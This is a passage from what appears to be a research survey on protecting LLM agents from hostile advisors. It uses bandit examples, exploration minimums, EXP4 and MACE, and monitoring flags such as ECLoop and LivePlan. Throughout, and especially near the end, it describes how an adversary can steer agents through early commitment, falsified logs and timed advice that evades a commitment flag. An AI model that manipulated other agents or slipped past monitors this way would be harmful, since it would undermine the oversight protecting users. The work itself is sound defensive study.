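Whether an agent is stubborn or deferential may depend on what challenges it. In the bandit games, the agent could see its earlier choices, and the only evidence against them was a series of disappointing results. Gemma faced direct disagreement and gave way most often when it had no visible answer of its own. If one agent had both tendencies, a hostile advisor would do best to speak before the agent had chosen or while it was still unsure. Once the agent had acted on the advice, the choice would appear in its history as its own, and it might keep defending it without further encouragement. None of these studies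 tested that sequence.

### What an early push could be worth

The example of services A and B shows how much an advisor might gain from one well-timed recommendation. Suppose that the agent tries each service once and then gives the remaining 48 jobs to the one with the better record. The two trials can turn out in four ways:

| First job on A | First job on B | Probability | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
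| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | A leads |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Tie |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Tie |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | B leads |

B leads 20% of the time, and the services tie 50% of the time. If the agent breaks ties at random, it settles on B 45% of the time (20% plus half of 50%). If it lets the hostile advisor break them, it settles on B 70% of the time (20% plus 50%). If an honest advisor broke them, it would settle on B only 20% of the time.

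Each choice of B, including the one trial, adds 0.1 to the expected regret. Over all 50 jobs, the expected regret is about 2.3 with random tie-breaking, 3.5 with the hostile advisor and 1.1 with the honest one. The hostile advisor therefore increases the loss by about half compared with random tie-breaking, without lying about the data. The records are equal when it recommends B, so checking its claims against the job log would reveal nothing wrong.

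The calculation assumes that the agent never switches after the first two jobs. That is extreme, but not far from what Wang and colleagues observed. B would fail about 24 of the 48 remaining jobs, so an agent that switched after only 3% of failures would switch less than once on average.

Researchers have measured early lock-in without an advisor and, separately, how readily models give way to contrary advice. They have not shown that a single message from an advisor, sent when the agent's options are tied, leads to lasting lock-in. The malicious advisor that Robinson and colleagues tested sent a message at every move, so we can't tell how much of the large loss it caused came from the first message.

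### An adversary that controls the rewards

The closest test, in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had an adversary that gave no advice. It used a similar game with two planets, and the adversary decided when each planet gave a reward. Over 100 trials, the adversary had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each planet, so it couldn't give its target planet more rewards than the other. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict each LLM's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against that network, and finally tested it against the LLM.

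| Model | Target chosen without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The adversary put many of the target planet's rewards at the start, then added just enough to keep the model preferring that planet. It placed the other planet's rewards in trials where it expected the model to choose the target, so the model rarely saw them. This is direct evidence that an adversary can exploit early commitment in these older models. However, the experiment measured control over the model's choices rather than lost reward, since both planets had the same number of rewards to give.

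An advisor that can only send messages has no such power over the results. But if it could predict which jobs were likely to fail, it could recommend A only for those, giving A a genuinely poor record. This wouldn't work in the example, where each service's chance of success is the same on every job, but real tasks vary in difficulty.

GPT-3.5 was the hardest of the four models to steer and switched most often after finding nothing. This flexibility did not protect it in a second game, where the models could invest money with an adversary that chose how much to return. GPT-3.5 kept investing heavily despite poor repayments and lost more to the adversary than any of the other three.

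## How would an exploration minimum work?

In the example of services A and B, an exploration minimum could require the agent to try each service ten times before keeping the one with the better record. This would cut the expected loss under a hostile advisor from 5.0 successes to 2.2. If the advisor were honest, the same rule would lose an expected 1.7 successes, because following the advice would have lost none. These figures are calculated, and none of the experiments described below tested an exploration minimum against a hostile advisor.

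### Ways to require exploration

The simplest rule sets a fixed number of trials per option. For example, the agent sends ten jobs to each service, then gives the rest to the one with more successes. The program that runs the agent can count the trials and block an early commitment, so the rule doesn't depend on the model choosing to explore.

Another rule has the agent choose a service at random for a fixed share of jobs. With a 20% share, the agent assigns about ten of the 50 jobs at random, about five to each service. The agent never stops exploring, which helps if a service gets worse halfway through, but it also keeps sending jobs to the worse service after it is clear which one is better. Some methods therefore shrink the share over time. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes one of these, the epoch-greedy algorithm.

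A bonus for untested options lets the results determine how much exploration takes place. In the version of Upper Confidence Bound that Choi and colleagues used, each option gets the score

Score = success rate so far + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. Suppose that A failed its only job and B succeeded on two of four. When the agent assigns the sixth job, A scores 0 + √(ln 6 / 1) = 1.34 and B scores 0.5 + √(ln 6 / 4) = 1.17, so A gets another chance.

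When a choice happens only once, the rule has to require inspection instead of trials. An agent buying one of four cars, for example, cannot try them all first, but the rule might make it open all four listings and note each car's price, condition and seller history before buying. If services being compared had published complete logs of past jobs, reading those logs would give the same kind of information as running trials, without using up any jobs. The agent has to read the listings or logs itself, because an advisor's summary could leave out evidence against the option it prefers.

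Each of these rules also needs a second part that determines what happens after exploration. The table shows the expected number of successes lost over 50 jobs. When the agent follows the record, the advisor breaks any ties.

| What the agent does | Hostile advisor | Honest advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice on every job | 5.0 | 0 |
| Picks at random on 20% of jobs, follows the advice on the rest | 4.5 | 0.5 |
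| Tries each service 10 times, then follows the advice | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries each service once, then keeps the better record | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Tries each service 10 times, then keeps the better record | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tries each service 20 times, then keeps the better record | 2.3 | 2.2 |

An agent that explores and then goes back to obeying the advisor gains little protection. Ten trials of each service reduce the loss by only 1.0 if the agent ignores the results, but by 2.8 if it uses them to assign the remaining jobs.

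### How much ten trials can show

After ten trials each, A has six successes on average and B has five. B leads with probability 0.248, and the two tie with probability 0.160. If a hostile advisor breaks ties, the agent therefore chooses B 41% of the time, compared with 70% when it tries each service only once.

The ten forced trials of B lose an expected 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 success. Sending the other 30 jobs to B would lose another 3.0, and the chance of that is 0.408, so the expected loss from those jobs is 3.0 × 0.408, or about 1.2. If an honest advisor breaks the ties, the chance falls to 0.248 and the expected loss to 3.0 × 0.248, or about 0.7.

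An unadvised agent that tries each service once, and breaks ties at random, loses about 2.3 successes. Relative to this baseline, the ten-trial rule prevents all the harm that a hostile advisor would do to an obedient agent. But it keeps only 23% of the benefit of honest advice, because it reduces the loss from 2.3 to 1.7, while obeying would reduce it to zero. The rule does better on average than always obeying only if more than about 39% of advisors are hostile.

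More trials would make the result more reliable, but the task is too short for that. To have a 95% chance that A is ahead, the number of trials needed for each service is approximately

n = 1.645² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 133.

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in the upper tail. The bracket adds the variance of a single result from A to that of a single result from B, and 0.1 is the gap between their success rates. Two sets of 133 trials require 266 jobs, more than five times as many as the agent has.

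The required number of trials falls quickly as the gap in success rates widens. If B succeeded only 30% of the time, about 14 trials of each service would be enough. A short exploration phase can therefore expose very bad advice, but it often misses slightly bad advice, which does less damage per job.

The best minimum also depends on the length of the task. With 50 jobs and a hostile advisor, minimums from about 10 to 15 trials per service give nearly the same loss. With 500 jobs, the best minimum is around 65 trials, with an expected loss of about 12 successes, compared with 50 for an obedient agent.

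### Exploring options and exploring advisors

Trying both A and B teaches the agent about the services. The agent can also learn which advisors are worth listening to by varying whose recommendation it follows. Neither kind of exploration replaces the other. For example, an agent that consults five advisors who all recommend B has compared advisors but still has no evidence about A.

EXP4, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 2002, combines the two kinds of exploration. Every advisor gives a probability for each option, so a firm recommendation of B is 0% for A and 100% for B. The algorithm averages these probabilities, giving more weight to advisors whose past advice has paid off, and adds a small equal chance for every option. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives the probability of choosing option j as

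pⱼ = (1 − γ) × (Σᵢ wᵢξᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ) + γ/K,

where wᵢ is the weight of advisor i, ξᵢⱼ is the probability that advisor i gives to option j, K is the number of options and γ is the share set aside for uniform exploration.

The agent draws an option from these probabilities and sees the reward. The algorithm then divides the reward by the probability of the chosen option. A success with an option that had a 10% chance counts ten times, which makes up for how rarely the agent sees results from that option. Options that the agent did not choose get an estimate of zero. Each weight then changes by the rule

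new wᵢ = old wᵢ × exp((γ/K) × Σⱼ ξᵢⱼr̂ⱼ),

where r̂ⱼ is the estimated reward of option j. As *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (2026) explains, an advisor gains the most weight when it was confident about an option that turned out to pay well.

Suppose that the pool for services A and B has three members: the hostile advisor, which always recommends B; the agent's own judgement, which always favours A; and a uniform advisor, which gives each service 50%. With equal starting weights and γ = 0.2, each service has a 50% chance of getting the first job. If the job goes to B and succeeds, the estimated reward is 1/0.5 = 2. The hostile advisor's weight rises by 22%, the uniform advisor's rises by 11%, and the agent's own stays the same. If the job fails, no weight changes.

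Because A succeeds slightly more often, the weight of the agent's own judgement grows relative to the hostile advisor's, but very slowly. After 50 jobs, it would typically be only about 1.6 times the advisor's, and a few lucky results for B could easily give the advisor more weight.

For a suitable γ, the survey derives the bound

Regret ≤ 2.63 √(G K ln N),

where N is the number of advisors and G is the total reward that the best of them would have earned. The proof assumes that the agent knows the length of the task in advance and that the pool includes a uniform advisor. In the example, the bound is 2.63 × √(30 × 2 × ln 3), or about 21 successes, although even an obedient agent loses only 5. The guaranteed loss becomes smaller than the cost of obeying the hostile advisor only in tasks of more than about 900 jobs. Actual losses would normally be well below the bound, but EXP4 offers no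 useful guarantee for a task as short as this one.

The bound also depends on which advisors are in the pool. *Explore no more* (2015) defines regret in this setting as the gap between the agent's results and those of the best advisor available. If the hostile advisor were the only one, EXP4 with γ = 0.2 would send 45 of the 50 jobs to B and lose 4.5 successes, yet by this measure it would have no regret, because it would have done better than its only advisor. If the agent adds its own judgement to the pool, then over a long enough task it does almost as well as that judgement, or better if another advisor's advice is better.

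For this to work, the agent should record its own recommendation before it reads anyone else's. Otherwise the hostile advisor might sway both members of the pool. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the judgement the agent formed during the task. If bad advice has left it with few trials of A, that judgement may be worse than the one it would have formed alone.

Later work found that the uniform share is not strictly necessary. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that a regret bound still holds when γ is zero, because the algorithm always gives every advisor some chance of being followed. *Explore no more* also drops the extra exploration from its version of EXP4. A uniform share is still useful as protection against manipulation, because if every advisor, including the agent's own judgement, favoured B, only random choices would keep testing A.

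### How MACE chooses whom to consult

Choi and colleagues designed their exploration method, MACE, for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. In each round, an agent chooses one peer, reads that peer's answer and revises its own. The peers act as advisors, whereas the helpers in the delegation experiment did the job themselves.

Before each choice, MACE describes every candidate with nine numbers. Three measure how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own, in single words, pairs of words and groups of three. Another three measure how much it differs from everyone else's. The rest are the peer's average past reward, the round of the discussion and a constant. MACE then applies a rule known as LinUCB:

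Score = θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is the list of nine numbers and θ contains the weights the agent has learned for that peer, so θᵀx predicts how useful the peer will be. The matrix A summarises the situations in which the agent has already consulted the peer, and α controls the size of the uncertainty bonus. If the constant were the only feature and A started at its standard value, the bonus would be α/√(1 + n) after n consultations. It would fall to half its original size after three consultations and to a quarter after 15. With all nine features, a peer that the agent has consulted many times can still get a large bonus in an unfamiliar situation, such as its first strong disagreement with the agent.

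The agent consults the peer with the highest score, and MACE then grades the agent's revised answer against the correct one. The reward is half the improvement in grade plus half the new grade. On a question marked right or wrong, correcting a wrong answer earns 1, keeping a right answer earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0 and abandoning a right answer earns −0.5. MACE uses this reward to update its estimates for the chosen peer.

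Choi and colleagues prove that the expected regret of MACE grows no faster than √T log T over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a peer's usefulness is a fixed linear function of the nine features. An adversary that changes its behaviour during the task would violate that assumption.

In the case they constructed for an agent that always picks the peer with the best record so far, one peer succeeds 75% of the time and the others 25%. With two peers, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the good one fails its first trial while the bad one succeeds. The agent then stays with the bad peer and loses 0.5 expected successes per round for the rest of the task, so its expected regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/32. Adding peers makes this lock-in more likely, because there is a greater chance that at least one bad peer succeeds on its first trial.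 With ten peers, the chance of lock-in is about 23%.

The experiments compared MACE with three alternatives. Prompted agents saw the same features and had instructions to balance exploration and exploitation. Other agents picked peers at random or always consulted the same neighbour. On HotpotQA, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant to the question. On the Math500 and GPQA benchmarks of mathematics and science questions, the group consisted of GPT-5 and three much weaker models. The agents learned on half the questions, and MACE then answered the other half with its learned weights frozen. The table shows average accuracy after the last round of discussion:

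| Questions | MACE | Prompted | Random | Fixed neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, learning | 31.3% | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| HotpotQA, test | 26.9% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Math500, learning | 64.5% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Math500, test | 68.3% | 60.3% | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| GPQA, learning | 54.0% | 43.4% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| GPQA, test | 57.6% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, weights from HotpotQA | 18.2% | 12.3% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

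MACE did best in all seven rows. Prompted agents did worse than random selection in three of them, despite instructions to explore. On GPQA, a prompted GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 rounds. Rewriting the features as ordinary sentences did not help, so the format of the numbers was probably not the problem.

The test rows are the fairer comparison because, during learning, MACE received a score after every round, even on the question the agents were still discussing, so it could identify which peer had just helped. Its lead over random selection on HotpotQA fell from 4.0 points in learning to 3.0 in the test.

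The exploration bonus accounts for much of the improvement on HotpotQA. When Choi and colleagues removed it during learning, test accuracy fell from 26.9% to 19.3%, which was worse than random selection. A very small bonus also led to more regret than random selection, and a very large one made agents keep testing peers after they had enough evidence. The method helped less when the peers were similar. In a group of stronger models, including GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-5.4, MACE and prompted agents had similar regret, although MACE still answered more test questions correctly (76.5% versus 72.2%).

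No peer in these experiments was trying to mislead. Some had irrelevant passages and some were weak, so the results are evidence that an agent can learn to avoid unhelpful advisors, but not that it can resist hostile ones. MACE also learned to favour peers whose answers differed from the agent's own. A hostile advisor's answers would often differ too, so the agent might consult it more until bad results accumulated. Once the weights were frozen, a peer that had been honest during learning could turn hostile without losing its good reputation. MACE learned from scores based on the correct answers, which an agent at work usually doesn't have.

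### When more exploration does not help

An agent can try many alternatives and still choose badly. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 attempts at business tasks whose rules they had to discover. In the purchasing task, a model had to find the set of equipment that supported the most workers within a budget, without knowing how effective each item was. In the scheduling task, it had to match workers to jobs without knowing their preferences. The exploration rate in the purchasing task was the share of proposed plans that were distinct.

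More recent reasoning models generally had higher exploration rates, but the rates were not consistently related to the scores. Across the two tasks and three difficulty levels, the correlation was modest and not statistically significant in four of the six cases. In a separate test on the hardest purchasing problems, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro how many attempts it had and that only its best plan would count. Its exploration rate rose from 0.35 to 0.52, while its score fell from 35.5 to 11.1 out of 100. These changes may partly be due to chance, since each condition had only 12 problems, and the added instructions did not consistently raise exploration at the other difficulty levels.

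How well the models used feedback seemed to matter more. After each schedule it proposed, a model learned of at least one mistake, meaning a worker and a job that each ranked the other above their assigned match. On the hardest problems, models that repeated these mistakes less often scored much higher, and how often they did so accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. A simple procedure that corrected one randomly chosen reported mistake scored 76.0, better than every model except GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

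These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer imposed an exploration minimum on one of them. The tasks also had far more possible answers than a choice between two services, and involved no advisor. Still, they are a good reason not to treat the number of alternatives tried as a measure of protection.

In large tasks, a better rule might let the model suggest what to try and let a simple calculation choose the winner. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models were useful for suggesting candidates when there were many meaningful options. But all of the models did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past results. Agents may also need help with the suggestions. In the experiment by Karim and Keon, the list of untried variants led two of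 the models to pick much better ones on real protein data. But a hostile advisor who wrote such a list could leave out the best option.

### Where the rule fails

A minimum number of trials is dangerous when a single trial can do lasting harm. If the agent is choosing between websites and one installs malware, the rule would make it visit that site. If each trial of an option has a 1% chance of disaster, ten forced trials carry a total risk of almost 10%. In such cases the agent needs a way to test options without real consequences, such as running a code change on a copy of the software. If no such test exists, the rule should count inspections instead of trials.

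The minimum also uses more jobs as the number of options grows. Ten trials each for five services would use all 50 jobs, leaving none for the service that performed best. An advisor that could add options to the list could therefore waste every job on decoys, or add a dangerous option that the agent would then have to try. Someone other than the advisor has to decide which options the minimum applies to.

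An agent that makes a one-time choice can't learn from repeated results whether it was right. Inspecting more options can still help if the important facts are visible, but not if the agent trusts the advisor's interpretation of them. A rule requiring the agent to open all four listings might not have stopped it from accepting the malicious advisor's argument for the suspiciously cheap Camaro.

The rule also depends on the agent seeing true results. Suppose the hostile advisor changes one of A's successes to a failure in the log. After ten trials of each service, the chance that the agent settles on B rises from 41% to 59%. With two altered entries it rises to 75%, and the expected loss goes from 2.2 successes to about 3.2. If the agent asked the advisor to judge the quality of each job, one or two dishonest assessments would have the same effect, even if the advisor had no access to the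 log. The results should therefore come from a source that the advisor cannot influence, such as an automatic test or a payment record.

Finally, an agent can meet the required number without learning anything useful. It might open a listing and ignore its contents, so the program could require it to record specific facts from each listing. A hostile advisor might also steer the agent into testing A only on jobs that were likely to fail. Assigning trial jobs at random would prevent this.

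Developers can also check in advance whether an agent's trials tend to be informative. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures exploration by the best return that an agent could achieve with what it has discovered. If the agent achieves less than that, it has made poor use of its discoveries. If an agent had tested A only on hopeless jobs, even a perfect decision-maker using its results would choose B, so the measure would show that the ten trials had been worthless. The measure requires knowing the options' true value, which developers can do in a test environment but rarely in real use.

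## How would a premature-commitment flag work?

A premature-commitment flag compares how firmly an agent has settled on an option with how much evidence it has gathered, and triggers a response when the commitment is stronger than the evidence supports. In coding tasks, two systems that monitor agents for premature commitment and related problems raised success rates by about 5 to 15 percentage points. But in another experiment, acting on an accurate failure alarm cut one model's success rate by about 26 points. None of these experiments included a hostile advisor.

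### The parts of a flag

A flag needs a measure of commitment, a measure of evidence, a threshold and a response. For an agent choosing between services A and B, the flag might be triggered if at least eight of the last ten jobs went to one service and the agent has tried the other fewer than five times. The agent would then have to give the neglected service five jobs. The trial count prevents the rule from flagging an agent that has tested both services thoroughly and now has good reason to use only A.

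For a one-time choice, the flag can count the options the agent never inspected. It would go off if an agent were about to buy a car after opening only one of four listings.

A third measure flags a change of position with no new evidence. The agent records its choice before it reads the advice. If it then switches without opening a page or running a test, the advice is the likely cause. This measure targets persuasion most directly, but it can also fire when an honest advisor points out a real mistake. It might also fire very often, because Gemma, the model Kumaran and colleagues tested, readily changed its answers when an invented advisor disagreed.

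Developers can also run the same task several times without an advisor and note how long the agent usually takes to settle. If the advised agent settles much sooner, the flag fires.

### Holding an action until the evidence is in

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a program that sits between a coding agent and the software it is repairing. The paper defines premature commitment as editing code or submitting a repair before examining the relevant evidence.

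Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of action. For example, the agent may have to inspect every function that calls the one it wants to edit. ECLoop discards any requirement that it cannot link to a specific piece of code. It checks the rest against a log of what the agent opened and ran, so the agent can't meet a requirement simply by claiming it has. If any evidence is missing, ECLoop holds the action and lists what the agent still needs. After three holds on the same action, it lets the action through and records what is still missing.

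On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. With ECLoop, GPT-5-mini solved 68 tasks it had failed without it, and failed 9 it had solved without it. When the models instead reviewed and revised their own finished repairs, their success rates fell by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

ECLoop's ability to stop actions seems to matter. In a smaller test on 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system but 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence without stopping any actions.

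An advisor that can only send the agent messages could not shorten ECLoop's list, because the list comes from the bug report and the code. But ECLoop checks only that the agent has looked at the evidence, so a hostile advisor could still persuade the agent to misread it. Xu and colleagues also point out that the same model writes the requirements and does the repair, so it may overlook the same thing twice.

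### Watching the whole run

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that monitors a wider range of behaviour. It uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns, such as editing before locating the bug, submitting without testing, and repeating the same action. When a rule fires, LivePlan sends the agent a standard message or has a stronger model write advice for the next step. It blocks the more serious actions, up to five times in a row, and lets the others proceed with the advice attached.

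One rule fires when the agent has spent seven consecutive steps in the same phase of work. The researchers set this threshold from unassisted runs, in which the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed. Developers could set a threshold for advised agents the same way. But the two averages are close, so the rule probably also fires in some runs that are going well.

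The researchers compared LivePlan with a version that sent only standard messages and one in which the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps. These are the success rates on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs:

| Agent's model | Alone | Standard messages | Review every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
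| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across the three models, agents also failed fewer of the tasks they had solved alone, 11 with LivePlan compared with 44 under regular review. Some of the improvement may be luck, since agents often get different results on the same task. When the researchers kept only the tasks on which two unassisted runs had the same result, the gains shrank to between 3.4 and 9.9 points.

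LivePlan isn't a very selective alarm. It called the stronger model in 83% to 94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, so it works more like a routine review. That model was meant to help, but if the rules called a hostile advisor instead, every alert would give the advisor another chance to mislead the agent. Even honest advice sometimes backfired. In one comparison method, the advisor's plan for a task the agent had solved alone named a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a repair.

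### Comparing the model's internal states

Behavioural measures detect commitment only after it affects what the agent does. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Aman Mehta and Anupam Datta looked for an earlier sign in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and compared the hidden states at a fixed step:

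Similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs,

where hᵢ is the hidden state of run i. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Ten runs give 45 pairs. If the states were very similar, the researchers treated the agent as having committed.

They tested this on agents that searched for documents to answer 100 HotpotQA questions, running each question ten times. For Llama-3.1-70B, they measured similarity at step 4 and compared it with how much the total number of steps varied between runs. The correlation was −0.35, so more similar states went with more consistent behaviour, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the variation. At the same step, the correlation was −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at step 3. These last three figures come from whichever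 layer of the network gave the strongest correlation, which somewhat inflates them.

They also trained a monitor to predict which questions would produce consistent behaviour. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor reached 0.97, but only with ten runs per question and after they removed the middle 60% of questions, which were the hardest to classify. With three runs, it averaged 0.81. When they kept all the questions and split them in half, the best score for Llama with ten runs was 0.85.

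All these scores measure how well the monitor predicts consistency, not whether the agent is right. Llama's hidden states had an average similarity of 0.903 on questions it usually answered correctly and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. On hard questions, similarity did not even predict consistency (r = −0.02).

A simpler measure, the overlap in the text that the runs had retrieved, predicted consistency better, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers accounted for that text, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. This would be a problem for a flag in an advised system, because a message that appears in every run is also shared text. In a follow-up experiment, adding the same neutral filler to every run raised similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the agents' behaviour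 more consistent. An advisor's message could raise similarity in the same way, whether or not the agent accepted it.

### How many alerts would be real

A fairly accurate flag still produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose that an advisor manipulates 5% of an agent's decisions, and that the flag catches 80% of these and fires on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are manipulated and the flag catches 40. It also fires on 95 of the other 950. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

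40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is and how often the flag fires by mistake. If it still catches 80% of manipulated decisions, the shares are:

| Decisions manipulated | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |

Developers would have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates carefully, because an alarm can score well without using any information from the run. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) trained predictors to estimate from the first part of a coding agent's run whether it would fail. The predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, the predictors added nothing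 measurable.

A manipulation flag might likewise learn to fire on hard tasks, where agents may behave erratically with or without an advisor. A fair test would compare runs of the same model on the same task with honest and hostile advice. For ordinary failures, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

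### What to do after an alert

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that a good alarm can make an agent worse. They trained a small model to predict failure and let it interrupt three agents. The effect on the success rate is

Change = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of tasks that the agent fails without interruptions, r is the share of those failures that the interruptions fix, and d is the share of successes that they ruin. The interruptions help only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

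On the HotpotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the alarm and at most 38.5% of the time with any version of it, even though the alarm's overall AUROC was 0.94. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave r = 12% and d = 56%. At those rates, interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and in the pilot it failed about 89% of the time. In the full test, the best version of the alarm raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

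When the advisor is hostile, what the agent sees after the flag matters a lot. The simplest response is to ask the agent to reconsider its choice with the advice still in view, but there is little reason to expect this to help much. Self-review lowered success in the ECLoop experiment, and in one of the engineering conversations that Wiesmeier and colleagues published, the leader reconsidered and confirmed the advisor's wrong answer. Vasudev and colleagues compared undoing the agent's last action with adding a warning. On HotpotQA, undoing the action did less harm than the warning for all three models, but it never did better than not intervening.

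Forcing the agent to gather more evidence has better support, which comes from ECLoop. It also does little harm when the original decision was sound. If an agent has rightly settled on A, five forced trials of B reduce its expected successes by 0.5. As with an exploration minimum, the agent also has to use what it finds.

Another response is to hide the advice and have the agent decide again from scratch. Its earlier choice should also be hidden, because Gemma was more likely to stand by an answer it could see was its own. Based on the average solve rates Robinson and colleagues measured, hiding the advice would raise the chance of a correct choice by about 40.6 percentage points on a manipulated decision and lower it by 19.9 points on an honestly advised one. With the 40 real and 95 false alerts from the example, the agent would make about 16 more correct decisions on the real alerts and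 about 19 fewer on the false ones.

On these figures, hiding the advice does more good than harm only if more than about a third of alerts are real. The calculation assumes that the flagged decisions are typical of their kind. If the flag mainly caught cases where the malicious advice had worked, the benefit would be larger.

Having a person review every alert takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, the 135 alerts would take 22.5 hours, or about 34 minutes for each manipulated decision. The reviewer could also fall for the advice, as the students in the trivia experiment did, so it would be safer to show the reviewer the evidence before the advice.

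Restarting the run with the same advisor is a poor substitute for these responses. Shi and Assunção cite a coding system in which restarts triggered by a failure alarm raised success by only 0.2 points. In their own analysis of repeated runs, the same model often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, so a retry can help after bad luck. But a hostile advisor could repeat its advice in the new run.

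### When the correction comes late

If an agent has sent every job to B, an alert after ten jobs can still save up to 4.0 of the 5.0 successes it would otherwise lose. An alert after 40 jobs can save only 1.0. If the agent has already merged unsafe code, an alert may not prevent any of the damage.

Liu and colleagues describe a case in which help came too late. A reviewer model checked DeepSeek-V3's work every five steps. The agent found the bug at step 10, but the reviewer wrongly told it to keep searching. The reviewer suggested a repair after step 15, when the agent had already decided to stop. LivePlan usually intervened earlier. In all 244 cases where it turned a failure into a success, it first intervened during the first third of the run.

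Late correction can also cause new errors. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies a mathematical model in which a verifier responds to an agent's past error instead of its current one. In its simplest form,

New error = current error − k × (error d rounds ago),

where k is the strength of the correction and d is the delay. The error dies away only if k is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, about 0.62 with a delay of two rounds and about 0.28 with a delay of five.

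Suppose the error starts at 1 and k is 0.5. With no delay, the error halves every round. With a delay of five rounds, the verifier keeps correcting the original error after the agent has overcome it, and by the sixth round the error is −2. Similarly, an agent that receives old warnings about an advisor might keep rejecting its advice after the advice has become sound.

The evidence that LLM agents behave this way is limited. In one experiment, a program calculated the delayed corrections and the prompt instructed the agents to follow them. Across six models, between 58% and 100% of runs swung past the true value with a delay of five rounds, compared with at most 4% with no delay. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the rule that caused the swings. A more natural study with 400 factual questions could not establish whether delay made errors more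 or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The June version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), claimed that checking answers against facts eliminated the problem, but Itkin dropped that claim in the September revision.

### Fast good advice and slow bad advice

The flag described above can go off whether advice is honest or hostile. Much of an honest advisor's value is that it can recognise the right option and help an agent settle quickly. If A is the better of two services, A and B, an agent that follows honest advice sends its first ten jobs to A and one that follows hostile advice sends them to B, so both set off the flag. Comparing the time to settle with unadvised runs has the same weakness, because good advice is supposed to save time.

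A patient adversary could avoid the flag. Suppose it recommends A for the first five jobs and B for the remaining 45, and the agent obeys. By the time B dominates the last ten jobs, the agent has already tried A five times, so the flag never fires. The agent loses 4.5 successes, or 90% of what it would have lost by choosing B every time.

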